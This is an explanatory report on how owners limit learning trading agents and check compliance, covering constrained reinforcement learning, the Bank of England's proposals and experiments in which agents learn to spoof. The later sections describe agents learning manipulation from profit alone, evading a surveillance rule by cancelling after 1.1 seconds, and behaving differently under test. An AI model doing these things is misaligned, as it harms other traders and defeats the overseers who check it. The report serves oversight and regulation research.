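# Limiting what learning agents may do, and checking that they comply: trading agents as the test case

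## Learning agents, limits and compliance

A learning agent is a computer system that chooses its actions by a method it learned from data or experience, rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. Its owner sets the goal, and training determines how the agent pursues it. This makes learning agents useful, but it also means that nobody can tell from the code in advance what they will do. Owners therefore limit what an agent may do or continue to learn, and they need a way to check that the limits hold. Financial trading is a convenient test case because exchanges record orders, a machine can check many of the rules against those records, and the effect of a limit can be measured in money or lost trades.

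### An agent with 12,000 shares to buy

Suppose a pension fund decides to buy 12,000 shares of a company today and hands the purchase to a program. The program is an execution agent because it only carries out the fund's decision, buying the shares as cheaply as it can over an eight-hour trading day. If it sends one order for the whole amount, it drives the price up. If it waits, the price may rise for some other reason. So it decides every minute, 480 times in the day, how much to buy and what price to offer.

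At each decision the agent observes a state, which consists of current prices, the volumes on offer, the time left and the shares still to buy. It chooses an action using its policy, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines as a map from states to probability distributions over actions. The agent may therefore place different orders in the same state. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward. For a buyer, an obvious reward is the money saved compared with buying at the opening price.

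Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, built a selling counterpart to this agent. Each action splits the remaining shares into a fraction to sell at once, fractions to offer at several prices, and a fraction to hold back. The fractions cannot be negative and they add up to one, so no action can sell more shares than the agent has. The permitted set (the actions open to an agent in a given situation once all limits apply) therefore never includes overselling.

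This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, works by trial and error, usually in a simulated market. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to good results in similar circumstances, and less likely to repeat those that led to bad ones. When training ends, the owner can freeze the policy or let the agent keep learning in use. A frozen policy still responds to changes in the market, but the same state always produces the same distribution of actions. If the agent keeps learning, its response to the same state can change, so its good conduct in March is weaker evidence of how it will behave in June.

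Many firms fall between the two and retrain their models periodically. In 2022 the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, surveyed a sample of high-frequency trading firms. Its *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* describes how the firms regularly updated their models' weights, and each update could change how the algorithm traded. Those models only predicted prices, and programmers had written the rules that determined which order followed each prediction. The AFM points out that with reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a list of possible actions and does not know beforehand which one the model will take. It found no firm in its sample using reinforcement learning at the time.

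### The order book and two ways to misuse it

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of unfilled offers. A limit order is an offer to trade a stated quantity at a stated price or better. It waits in the book until somebody accepts it or its owner withdraws it, and the withdrawal is a cancellation. A market order takes the best prices on the other side immediately. Suppose the book for the fund's share looks like this, with prices in dollars:

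| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 50.04 | | 900 |
| 50.03 | | 500 |
| 50.02 | | 300 |
| 50.00 | 400 | |
| 49.99 | 600 | |
| 49.98 | 800 | |

The agent still has all 12,000 shares to buy. It sends a market order for 600 and gets 300 at 50.02 and 300 at 50.03, an average of 50.025, so the size of its order has cost it half a cent a share. It also places a limit order for 1,200 at 50.00, behind the 400 shares already waiting there, and holds back the other 10,200. The limit order would be cheaper, but it may never fill. If the price moves away, the agent cancels the order and tries again at another price, which is a normal part of trading.

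A market maker offers to buy and sell the same security at the same time. It might offer to buy at 50.00 and sell at 50.02, and it earns the two cents when both orders fill. According to Börse Frankfurt's glossary entry *market maker*, a market maker's prices are binding, and its presence keeps a security tradable when other investors' orders do not balance.

Market makers and other traders watch the order book for hints about the next price. Cheridito and Weiss note that more volume on the buying side makes a rise more likely, and spoofing exploits traders' reliance on such signals. In the book above, before the agent acts, sellers offer 1,700 shares and buyers want 1,800. Suppose the agent adds an offer to sell 5,000 shares at 50.04, intending to cancel it. Supply now appears to far exceed demand, so other programs lower their prices. The agent buys at the lower price and then cancels its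 offer.

American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The CFTC (2013), the US regulator of futures and swaps markets, reads the statute as requiring intent beyond recklessness. Cancelling an order in good faith is lawful, even if the order is partly filled, but a single order placed with the forbidden intent can be an offence. This rule is hard for a machine to enforce because the offence depends on why somebody placed an order, and the order itself contains only a price, a quantity and a side. Nobody has to program an algorithm to manipulate the market. The AFM thought it likely that a trading algorithm based on reinforcement learning would learn to do so if other algorithms were open to manipulation and it profited from the result.

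A self-match is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. If another of the fund's programs sells heavily enough to reach the agent's limit order at 50.00, the fund buys from itself, and the trade adds to market volume although nothing has changed hands. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, uses the broader term "self-trade" in *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) to cover unintended trades between orders from the same firm that do not change beneficial ownership. FINRA treats isolated self-trades as generally genuine, but firms must have procedures to review for and prevent a pattern of them from one algorithm or from related algorithms. A machine can recognise a self-match by comparing two account numbers, so self-matches are far easier to forbid than spoofing.

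### Where a limit can act

A breach is an attempted or completed action that breaks a stated limit. Whether a limit makes a breach impossible or only less likely depends largely on where the limit acts.

An owner can restrict the data the agent learns from and the observations it receives. An agent that never sees the orders of the fund's other clients cannot trade ahead of them on purpose, unless it can infer those orders from something else it sees. These restrictions are less effective against most kinds of misconduct. Hiding the volumes of sell orders makes it harder for the agent to learn when a false order would be profitable, but the agent can still place one and collect the reward.

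The owner can deduct a penalty from the agent's reward for unwanted behaviour, but the agent can still take the action. Suppose the owner deducts $5 whenever the agent cancels an order within a second of placing it. If placing and quickly cancelling a misleading order saves $20 on average, training will still favour it. A $30 deduction would make the trick unprofitable on average, but it would still be profitable on the rare occasion when it saves $100.

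Another kind of limit restricts the agent to a set of permitted actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) surveys methods for doing this and distinguishes three types: masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, replacement substitutes a safe action for a forbidden choice, and projection moves a forbidden choice to a nearby safe one. Replacement did best in the survey's benchmarks. Each method makes a breach impossible if the software computes the permitted set correctly and someone can state the limit in terms of single actions.

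An order check serves a similar purpose later, when the order is on its way to the market. Because it sits outside the agent and can reject what the agent sends, it can enforce limits even when the agent's policy is badly wrong. But the agent needs some permissible action left to take. Suppose the check caps purchases at 500 shares a minute, and the agent enters the last minute with 2,000 still to buy. It must either break the cap or leave the purchase incomplete. Cheridito and Weiss face the same choice with an agent that sells. They force it to sell whatever is left at the end, and mention a penalty for leftovers as the softer alternative. The discussion of the execution agent with hard limits covers how a shield, a filter that alters forbidden orders, handles such conflicts.

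Finally, an owner can limit retraining by fixing when it happens, what data it uses, and who must approve the result. Freezing the policy makes further learning impossible but doesn't correct any bad behaviour it has already learned. Requiring approval for each new version only makes a breach less likely, because the approval is no more reliable than the tests behind it. The AFM also raises the question of when an updated algorithm becomes a new one, since a retrained model may trade differently even if no one has changed its rules. Legal duties in Europe and elsewhere depend on the answer.

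This division also appears outside trading. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on language models, describes controls at similar stages: filters on inputs, verification of plans, permission gates and sandboxes around actions, diagnostics afterwards, and logs throughout.

### Reward under a budget

Researchers usually state the task of a limited agent as a constrained decision problem. Besides the reward, every action now carries a cost, a number that measures unwanted behaviour. Write R for the total reward in one session, C for the total cost, and d for the budget. The problem is to find the policy that will

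maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the sessions that the policy might produce. The full formalism, a constrained Markov decision process, also specifies the states, the actions and the probabilities with which one state follows another. For the share-buying agent, R might be the money saved in a day and C the number of orders it cancels within a second, with a budget of 25.

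The formulation is popular partly because cost and reward have the same mathematical form, so methods for increasing reward adapt easily to limiting cost, as Wachi and colleagues explain. Its weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with the same budget of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 sessions out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget, but one session in ten costs four times the budget. For the trading agent, that would be nine days with no suspicious cancellations followed by a day with a hundred, and the low mean would do little to reassure a supervisor investigating that day.

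Measurements show this gap too. Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard methods on simulated robot navigation and recorded both the mean cost and the average cost over the worst tenth of sessions. One method, constrained policy optimisation, kept its mean at 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. It also nearly stopped doing the task, earning a return of 2.9. Three of the other methods earned about 25 but exceeded the mean budget. Under four families of stricter constraints on the same task, return fell towards zero and the worst tenth still averaged above roughly 130. On simulated running and walking, however, several methods kept even the worst sessions within budget at a good return. Tetteh and Fleming's explanation is that controlling the worst sessions requires frequent sessions that are both safe and rewarding. That seems plausible, though most of their results rest on three training runs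 each, and every success was on a locomotion task. One would have to find out for each limit whether trading is more like walking or navigation.

A stricter formulation restricts the probability of a bad session. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses a condition of the form

P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

which says that a session stays within its budget with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ at 5%, the policy that misbehaves one day in ten fails. Such constraints are hard to optimise directly, but a well-chosen cost can make an average do the same job. In the construction of *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adapted to a day of 480 decisions, each decision that leads to a breach costs 1 − δ/480 and every other decision costs −δ/480. If the expected total is zero or less, the expected number of breaches a day is at most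 δ. The probability of at least one breach can never exceed the expected number, so it too is at most δ. The price is some excess caution. An agent that commits twenty breaches on one day in a hundred, and none otherwise, has an expected 0.2 breaches a day. It fails the average test at 5%, although only 1% of its days contain any breach at all.

The strictest version requires every action, not just the average, to stay under a threshold with probability one. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses this requirement to separate soft limits, which hold statistically over whole sessions, from hard limits, which test each action before it takes effect. The two can work together, since training under a soft limit leaves fewer actions for the hard limit to stop.

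### Four kinds of evidence

Stating a limit and showing that an agent keeps it are separate tasks. Evidence of compliance can come from proof, tests, monitoring during use, or an audit of the records.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has thought to test. For example, it can establish that an order check that rejects anything above 500 shares will never let a larger order reach the market. Tomashevskiy proves that a filter on simulated cars keeps the cost of every action below a threshold, provided that a permitted fallback always exists and the cost estimate is accurate. In the experiments, the filter cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a large improvement, though collisions still occurred. The theorem limits only the cost, which measured closeness to other vehicles as a stand-in for the danger of collision. Similarly, proving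 that a trading agent never cancels an order within a second does not prove that it never spoofs.

Tests show what an agent did in the situations tried. For a complex learned policy there may be no substitute, because, as the AFM observes, it may be impossible to know how such an algorithm will trade before running it. A test with too few trials can miss breaches. An agent that breaches a limit on 3% of days has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 independent test days without a breach, but over a year of 250 trading days it would breach the limit on seven or eight of them on average. A test can also be unrealistic. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the cost budget under the true workings of the environment, which the agent does not know, whereas a test usually takes place in a model of them. Recorded market data are especially unreliable for this purpose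 because, as Cheridito and Weiss point out, the traders in a historical record do not react to simulated orders. A false order in such a replay therefore misleads nobody, and the test cannot show whether the agent would profit from one.

Monitoring an agent in use covers its behaviour in the real market with real counterparties. It usually relies on surveillance rules, which check orders afterwards and raise an alert when they find a listed pattern. Monitoring can catch what the tests missed, and it can shorten a run of breaches by prompting someone to switch the agent off. But the alert comes only after the first breach, and a pattern missing from the list raises no alert. Several firms told the AFM that watching an algorithm's output was enough, however it reached its decisions. The regulator disagreed in part, because when an algorithm seems to have caused disorder, someone has to explain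 its behaviour before anyone can judge whether it was legitimate.

An audit of the records is the slowest of the four and the best suited to questions of intent. The CFTC separates spoofing from honest trading by looking at the market context, the pattern of a person's orders and how many of them were filled, which requires a record of past trading. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) summarises a case based on about 50 occasions of alleged spoofing between January and September 2019. The order came in May 2026, almost seven years later, and the trader settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). To find out why a learning agent placed an order, an auditor needs, besides the record of its orders, the version of the policy in force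 at that moment and what the agent observed. This is one reason for the tamper-evident logs that Qi and colleagues recommend.

### What a limit costs, and what it leaves to learn

Anyone who limits a learning agent has to ask how much performance is lost, compared with the same agent doing the same task without the limit. If the share-buying agent pays an average of $50.024 per share without a limit and $50.027 with a cap on order size, the cap adds $36 to the cost of 12,000 shares. That may be a small expense for what the cap prevents, but a cap that is harmless on quiet days might be expensive on the few days when speed matters.

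None of the four kinds of evidence is enough on its own to establish compliance, and the most realistic kind requires the agent to be trading already. One answer is to establish compliance in steps through controlled release, in which the agent starts under narrow limits and the owner widens them only after checking how it behaved. It is far from clear how much good behaviour the owner should require before each widening, or whether behaviour under tight limits is a good guide to behaviour under loose ones.

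Tight limits can prevent an agent from using what it has learned. Suppose the owner requires the agent to buy 12,000 shares in 480 minutes and caps it at 30 shares a minute. The agent could buy up to 14,400 shares in that time, so it has some freedom to buy faster when the price is good and wait when it is not. If the cap is 25, the agent must buy 25 shares every minute to finish, whatever it has learned about timing. This schedule is close to a standard rule that divides an order into equal blocks over time. Cheridito and Weiss use that rule as a benchmark, and their learned agent beat it in simulated markets. An owner who sets the cap at 25 has paid for training when it would have been simpler to write a fixed rule set, which is a list of conditions and actions that a person can read and that does not change in use.

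## The Bank of England proposal for deep trading agents

The share-buying agent only carries out somebody else's decision. An agent that also decides what to trade has far more to learn, and its owner will find it harder to list in advance what it must not do. Jonathan Hall considered such agents in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech at the University of Exeter. Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. He was giving his own views, so his proposal is not Bank policy, although several of its ideas have since appeared in Bank publications.

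Hall uses "deep trading agent" to mean a deep neural network that selects and executes trading strategies. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of connected calculations, and training adjusts the weights of the connections. Adding layers makes the output harder to predict. Hall's main concern is that trading by these agents could lead a market to amplify shocks instead of absorbing them. He invented two agents, Val and Flo, to show how this could happen.

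### Val, which trades on fair value

Val estimates what an asset should be worth, buys when the market price is lower and sells when it is higher. Its makers would train it on past prices and economic data until it could simulate the market's response to news, then add limits on risk and losses. They might also repeatedly ask people to choose between two of its proposed actions, and adjust its reward to fit those choices. Hall points out that this last method, which people use because they cannot write down the reward they want, has the drawback of producing a reward function that nobody knows.

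Val could make a mistake. In 2014 researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, and an image-recognition network classified it as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices could switch Val from buying to heavy selling. Such an error would be harder to spot than the misclassified panda, because someone watching Val would struggle to tell it from a real discovery in the price data.

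Val could also do damage by succeeding, because investors would move their money to it and competitors would leave the market. With more money chasing the same opportunities, funds would have to borrow more to keep up their returns. A fund that invests $100 million of its own money and $900 million of borrowed money loses its entire $100 million if its assets fall by 10%. Hall compares this with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which almost collapsed in 1998 and needed a rescue coordinated by the Federal Reserve. He told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that LTCM's positions were too large to survive a period in which prices moved away from fair value, even though its model had not become wrong.

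Hall's intuition is that the danger grows if most firms settle on similar models and data, because their agents will then tend to buy and sell together. Agents with different data and time horizons could instead keep the market diverse, and he thinks new models may well increase diversity at first and reduce it later.

### Flo, which trades on other traders

Flo predicts what other traders will do. If it predicts heavy selling, it sells first, even when the price is already below fair value, and so pushes the price down further. Some high-frequency trading programs already do this over short periods by analysing the order book, or by submitting small orders and observing the response.

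Flo can be dangerous even when its predictions are right. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but Flo can profit from one, so training may teach Flo to make such shifts larger. For example, a fund might have to sell its shares if the price drops below $95, and the current price might be $96. Flo borrows 10,000 shares and sells them at an average of $95.50, which pushes the price below $95. The fund's forced sales push it down to $90, and Flo buys the shares back at an average of $91, making $45,000. If the price were $110, Flo would have no reason to do this, and the same policy would look harmless. Hall worries that such an incentive could stay hidden on normal days and appear only when a shock hits.

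Other learning agents make Flo harder to assess. Hall cites a simulation study in which trading agents learned to collude without being told to. He also mentions opponent shaping, in which agents influence one another's learning. This could change Flo's behaviour after its owner has tested it.

### Hall's remedies

Hall wants every trading algorithm to have internal stop limits, which constrain it once its risk or losses reach a set level. Like an order check, a stop limit is more reliable if separate software enforces it. Even a reliable stop limit can make a market fall worse. If ten funds hold the same asset and each must sell after a 3% loss, a 3% fall triggers ten sales, which probably push the price down further. Hall acknowledges this problem and cites flash crashes, in which high-frequency firms set off a self-reinforcing wave of selling.

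Human oversight, including a kill switch, is meant to deal with what the stop limits miss. Managers would watch the agent's output for erratic behaviour and turn the agent off if necessary. These markets move too fast for them to approve each order. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, doubts in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that a person could realistically sign off everything that agents do. A kill switch also leaves the firm holding whatever the agent had bought, and somebody must then decide whether to sell it into a falling market.

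Before release, Hall would test the agent in a sandbox, a simulated market with many other agents. Unlike the traders in recorded data, these agents can react to what it does. In a sandbox, Flo's attempt to force a fund to sell could succeed, and the testers would see it. However, the test is only as good as the other agents in it, and a firm does not have its competitors' models. The Bank for International Settlements has begun a related experiment with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) places agents built on language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers. Its poster includes plans to compare them with rule-based agents, find out what makes their behaviour correlated, and try interventions.

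Hall's next remedy is to train the agent on the regulator's rule book. He takes the idea from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model assessed its own answers against a written "constitution" and was trained to follow it more closely. Regulators or trading venues could require Flo to be trained this way on their own rules, though Hall is unsure that they need to, since managers already have to ensure that their algorithms comply. The method suits a model that can process text, but for a network that takes in only prices and volumes, someone would have to turn the rules into penalties or examples. This is especially difficult for an offence such as spoofing, which depends on intent.

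An agent trained on the rules once may not retain them. When a neural network learns from new data, it can overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A firm might retrain Flo on a volatile quarter and accidentally erase its training against market abuse. Hall therefore wants managers to keep reinforcing the rules, and to update the training whenever the agent's behaviour differs from what the regulator intended. Freezing the policy would prevent this kind of forgetting, but a frozen Val might be unable to adjust when the market changes. Hall thinks current networks handle this trade-off worse than people do.

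Finally, Hall proposes adversarial stress tests. A conventional stress test takes a scenario, such as a repeat of an earlier crash, and checks whether the firm would survive. An adversarial test searches for the conditions under which the agent behaves worst. The search is necessary because a neural network may not respond smoothly, so good behaviour after price falls of 3% and 4% does not guarantee good behaviour after a fall of 3.5%. He would use these tests to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks, and would repeat them in case forgetting or opponent shaping had changed the agent.

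In his evidence to the Treasury Committee, Hall linked this remedy to the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had packaged mortgages into securities that earned high ratings because the mortgages seemed unlikely to fail together. When borrowers across the United States got into trouble at once, the correlation between defaults rose sharply, and the firms that lost most had not realised how much depended on it. An adversarial test might reveal such a dependence before it causes losses.

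### Complying and not getting caught

Hall also asks for tests of whether an agent's behaviour is consistent with "valuing regulatory compliance itself, rather than just not getting caught". Nobody can read an agent's values directly from the orders it places, but behaving consistently with this value means following the rules even when a breach would be profitable and nobody would detect it.

Ordinary tests can't easily show whether an agent values compliance, because the testers are watching. Suppose a breach earns $10,000 and the penalty if caught is $50,000. An agent that only weighs the expected gain against the expected penalty will break the rule whenever the chance of detection is below 20%, while one that values compliance will keep it whatever the chance. In a test where the examiners record and check every order, detection is almost certain, so both agents will comply however long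 the test runs.

An agent can learn to avoid detection without any concept of being caught. Suppose Flo's owner penalises Flo whenever a surveillance rule flags an order for being cancelled within a second. Flo might learn to place the same misleading orders and cancel them after 1.1 seconds. It would then pass any test that uses the same rule, though a different rule, not used in training, might flag the orders.

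With a more capable agent, the examiners could make the monitoring appear to be off, but this helps only if the agent does not recognise the test. Breeden refers to evidence that some models behave differently in testing and in real use. Flo is also hard to test because its harmful incentive may appear only in a market shock. A clean result in a well-designed test is much weaker evidence for an agent than the strong evidence a breach provides against it. This is a reason to keep stop limits even on an agent that has passed, because a limit enforced from outside works regardless of why the agent complies.

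### The manager's responsibility for complexity

A manager who cannot follow a network's calculations may rely on a simplified account of what drives its decisions. Hall warns that the same account can fit several models that differ subtly. If an agent makes 480 decisions a day, an account that matched 99% of them would still miss about five, and those five could include the ones that cause a crash.

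Hall would not let the manager excuse such a crash by arguing that the model had behaved differently from its simplified account. The manager could have used a simpler model and explicitly chose the complex one, so if the difference between the two causes a problem, "that difference is the manager's responsibility". David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, similarly told the Treasury Committee that failing to understand a system was no defence. He said the FCA had already taken enforcement action over a poorly understood algorithm in short-term lending.

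The argument is persuasive because the firm that earns the extra profit from a complex model also bears the extra risk. Suppose the complex model earns $200,000 a year more than the simple one but adds a 10% annual chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so a manager who is accountable for it should choose the simple model. As a less dangerous compromise, Hall suggests using deep learning to find trading signals and more predictable algorithms to do the trading, which he understands some firms already do.

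Responsibility of this kind is less effective against harm that no single firm causes. Ten managers could each run a version of Val that does what its simplified account predicts, and the market could still crash if all ten sold at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which sets out the FPC's view of AI, makes the general point that firms' collective behaviour can threaten stability even when each manages its own risks well. Losses can also exceed what the responsible firm can pay.

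### What the Bank has said since 2024

The FPC adopted much of Hall's diagnosis in that April 2025 report. It warned that more advanced trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and amplify shocks. Another of its warnings was essentially Hall's worry about Flo, that increasingly autonomous programs might manipulate markets and create crises because they could profit from them. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) drew attention to this warning.

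When Hall appeared before the Treasury Committee that October, he argued that the riskier a model was to use, the better a firm should understand it. He said an AI research assistant was much less risky than an AI trading agent, and that where the risk was material, the firm had to understand the model almost fully. Asked about planning for an AI-driven crash, he said the Bank had run a system-wide stress test and could add an AI scenario in future. The FPC had made no recommendations on AI because it saw no systemic risk from what firms had adopted so far.

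The committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach, as Jones (2026) reported in *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. In April, Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that the Bank is working with international counterparts on simulations of herding among trading agents, and that the FPC has asked for further work on agentic AI (systems that act autonomously) in payments and markets. In reply to the committee's call for AI-specific stress tests, she described scenario analysis that would feed into the Bank's broader stress testing.

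The letter also raises the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. This would go further than Hall's rule book, which mainly lists what an agent may not do. An agent could, for example, earn a reward for continuing to offer prices during a crisis, although its owner would make less profit when doing so was expensive.

In her June speech, Breeden added that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals, and asked whether markets needed kill switches that could limit or stop trading everywhere. Individual responsibility misses the case where each firm's agent seems acceptable but their combined effect does not, and a market-wide switch addresses it. In November, Hall repeated his warnings about collusion, volatility and the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two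 weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups.

### How hypothetical the agents still are

In 2024 Hall acknowledged the obvious objection that Val and Flo did not exist. He cited the Dutch regulator's survey of trading firms, which found that they mostly used linear and logistic regression, much simpler methods than neural networks. The firms' models used features such as order book size and recent price trends, with no information about fundamental value. The Bank of England reported in April 2025 that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed.

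The position had changed only partly by late 2026. Hall had told the Treasury Committee that quantitative and high-frequency market making would probably adopt the newest technology fastest, and that this was already happening at a very early stage. In June 2026 Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. There are small exceptions. *Can large language models trade?*, Lopez-Lira's slides for a Bank of Finland event, lists deployed strategies that are based on language models and have 50 million under management, in an unstated currency.

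The reply therefore weakens any case for urgent restrictions in 2024, but it is a poor reason to delay the tests, which are most useful before firms depend on the agents. Hall's proposal has not been tried on a widely used deep trading agent, so nobody knows how much his limits would reduce performance.

Hall's agents, Val and Flo, learn mainly from market data, whereas the agents that central banks are now studying in Project Logos are built on language models. Such an agent can read a rule book, which makes one of Hall's remedies easier to apply. But it can also read other text, and Hall notes that targeted prompts seem able to override relationships a model has already learned. Freezing the model's weights would not prevent this.

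## A trading agent that learns to spoof, and training it not to

An agent that takes in only prices and volumes cannot read a rule book, so training it on the rules, as Hall suggests, means turning them into penalties or examples. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd of Bowdoin College tried this for the rule against spoofing. He first trained a program to recognise spoofing. He then built an agent that learned to spoof a simulated market, although it was instructed only to make a profit, and used the recogniser to steer it away from spoofing. The agent's profit fell by about two-thirds and the recogniser detected little remaining spoofing, but it is less clear that the agent had stopped misleading other traders.

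### The market and the recogniser

Byrd needed traders that could react to a false order, so he used a simulated market with 1,010 traders. Five hundred bid and offer at random around a private valuation, and another 500 trade whenever the market price differs from their own valuation. The other ten are fast traders that predict short-term price moves from the order book, so they are the likely victims of spoofing. Gu et al. (2024) similarly divide their simulated traders into those that disregard the order book and those that rely on it.

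Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and compared it with an honest version over 1,160 simulated days. The spoofer made money at the expense of the fast traders. The other thousand traders gained a little, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

These runs also supplied the training data for the recogniser. Byrd cut each trader's record into blocks of twenty consecutive actions and labelled a block as spoofing if it came from the spoofing program. About 85,000 of the 2.6 million blocks did. A neural network learned to score each block between 0 and 1, with a high score for blocks that looked like spoofing. Its only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or to sell. On roughly 520,000 blocks not used in training, it missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms.

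That test is easier than detecting real spoofers, because the network only had to pick one program out of many simple ones. Real spoofers differ from one another, and honest traders often cancel orders too. A version of the network given only the sequence of orders and cancellations did almost as well, which suggests that few of the simulated honest traders cancelled in a similar way.

### Learning to spoof from profit alone

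Byrd then replaced the hand-written spoofer with a learning agent. The agent's state consists of up to seven yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owns stock and whether it has unfilled orders. Its six actions are each innocent on their own, and include buying at once, offering to buy slightly below the market price, selling everything and cancelling all open orders. The reward is the profit or loss on each completed trade, less a small fee for every message to the exchange.

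Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days, measured it over ten more, and repeated the experiment ten times. The agent earned an average of $23,644 to $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders. An honest policy that Byrd wrote by hand earned $517. The recogniser gave the learning agent an average score of 0.755, close to the 0.842 it gave a hand-written spoofing policy that used the same actions. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to spoof.

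The agent had a small search problem, because seven yes-or-no facts allow at most 128 situations. Byrd had also already checked that these facts and the agent's actions were enough to write a profitable spoofing policy. An agent with thousands of inputs would face a much longer search.

The agent needs no concept of deceit because of the way it values actions. It uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q for each action a in each state s:

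Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is a discount on later rewards. A misleading order earns nothing when the agent places it. But imagine that it costs 1 in fees and raises the chance of a sale worth 20 from 30% to 60%. Ignoring the discount, placing the order is worth 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 11, while waiting is worth 0.3 × 20 = 6. The agent will therefore come to favour the order. The traders it misled appear in this calculation only as a better chance of selling.

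Two experiments from 2026 suggest the same for manipulation through actual trades. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent that had to begin and end with no stock, so that it could profit only from its own effect on prices. At intermediate volatility, it learned to profit this way even from limited data. It also beat a conventional method that knew the form of the market's equations but had to estimate their parameters. At high volatility, neither method succeeded. An agent that trains in a turbulent market could therefore look harmless, then learn to manipulate once the market calms.

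*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) tested whether a badly chosen reward caused the manipulation. Its agent had received a bonus for completing trading cycles. After retraining on final return alone, the agent still manipulated the market, and its average return rose from 43% to 51%. A simple network with 162 adjustable parameters also learned the strategy, and it is hard to see how such a network could represent the idea of deception.

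### When spoofing is the best strategy

Byrd tested one algorithm in an artificial market. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) asked when spoofing is the best strategy available, because any algorithm that can find the best strategy will then learn to spoof. Their market maker observes how much stock it holds and whether the order book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. It maximises its profit minus a penalty of α × q², where q is its holding and α measures its aversion to holding stock. As in Byrd's experiment, no single action is manipulative.

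The state of the book affects how quickly orders fill. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) contains a later version of this work, with estimates from Nasdaq data for April 2023. An offer to sell Cisco shares at the best price had about a 7% chance of filling within five seconds when the book was sell-heavy, and about an 18% chance when it was buy-heavy. A market maker that can make the book look buy-heavy can therefore sell sooner.

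Cartea and colleagues derived conditions on these probabilities under which the best strategy includes spoofing. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, an algorithm would learn to spoof within some range of α. In their model, spoofing is the correct solution to the problem the owner set, so a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably.

In the model, a high enough α also prevents spoofing without a recogniser. A misleading order sometimes fills by accident and leaves the market maker with more unwanted stock. When α is high enough, this risk outweighs the gain from spoofing, so the algorithm does not learn to do it. But a market maker with a very high α gets rid of stock through market orders, so it pays the difference between buying and selling prices instead of earning it.

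### Intent and the size of a penalty

To penalise spoofing, a programmer needs a function that computes a penalty from the agent's orders, but the legal definition of spoofing depends on intent. Suppose two traders each place an order for 1,000 shares and cancel it two seconds later. One wanted the shares until some news arrived, and the other never wanted them. If their records are identical, any function of those records must give both the same penalty.

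A learning agent may have no intent to spoof. The CFTC's guidance does not treat reckless trading as spoofing, so Byrd thinks that an agent that spoofs inadvertently may not currently break the rule. García Arenas points out another gap. An order that expires by itself can mislead other traders just as well as a cancelled one, but nobody has cancelled it. He also found that a manipulative strategy sometimes does better if the misleading order fills, and he uses "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker would prefer that the order not fill.

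This preference could be a rough substitute for intent. Suppose the agent estimates its future profit at 40 if an order fills and 55 if it does not. The order is then more useful to it unfilled, which is close to what the law means by spoofing. An examiner with access to these estimates could calculate the difference without asking what the agent meant. But the estimates have to be accurate, and a regulator who sees only the orders cannot make the comparison.

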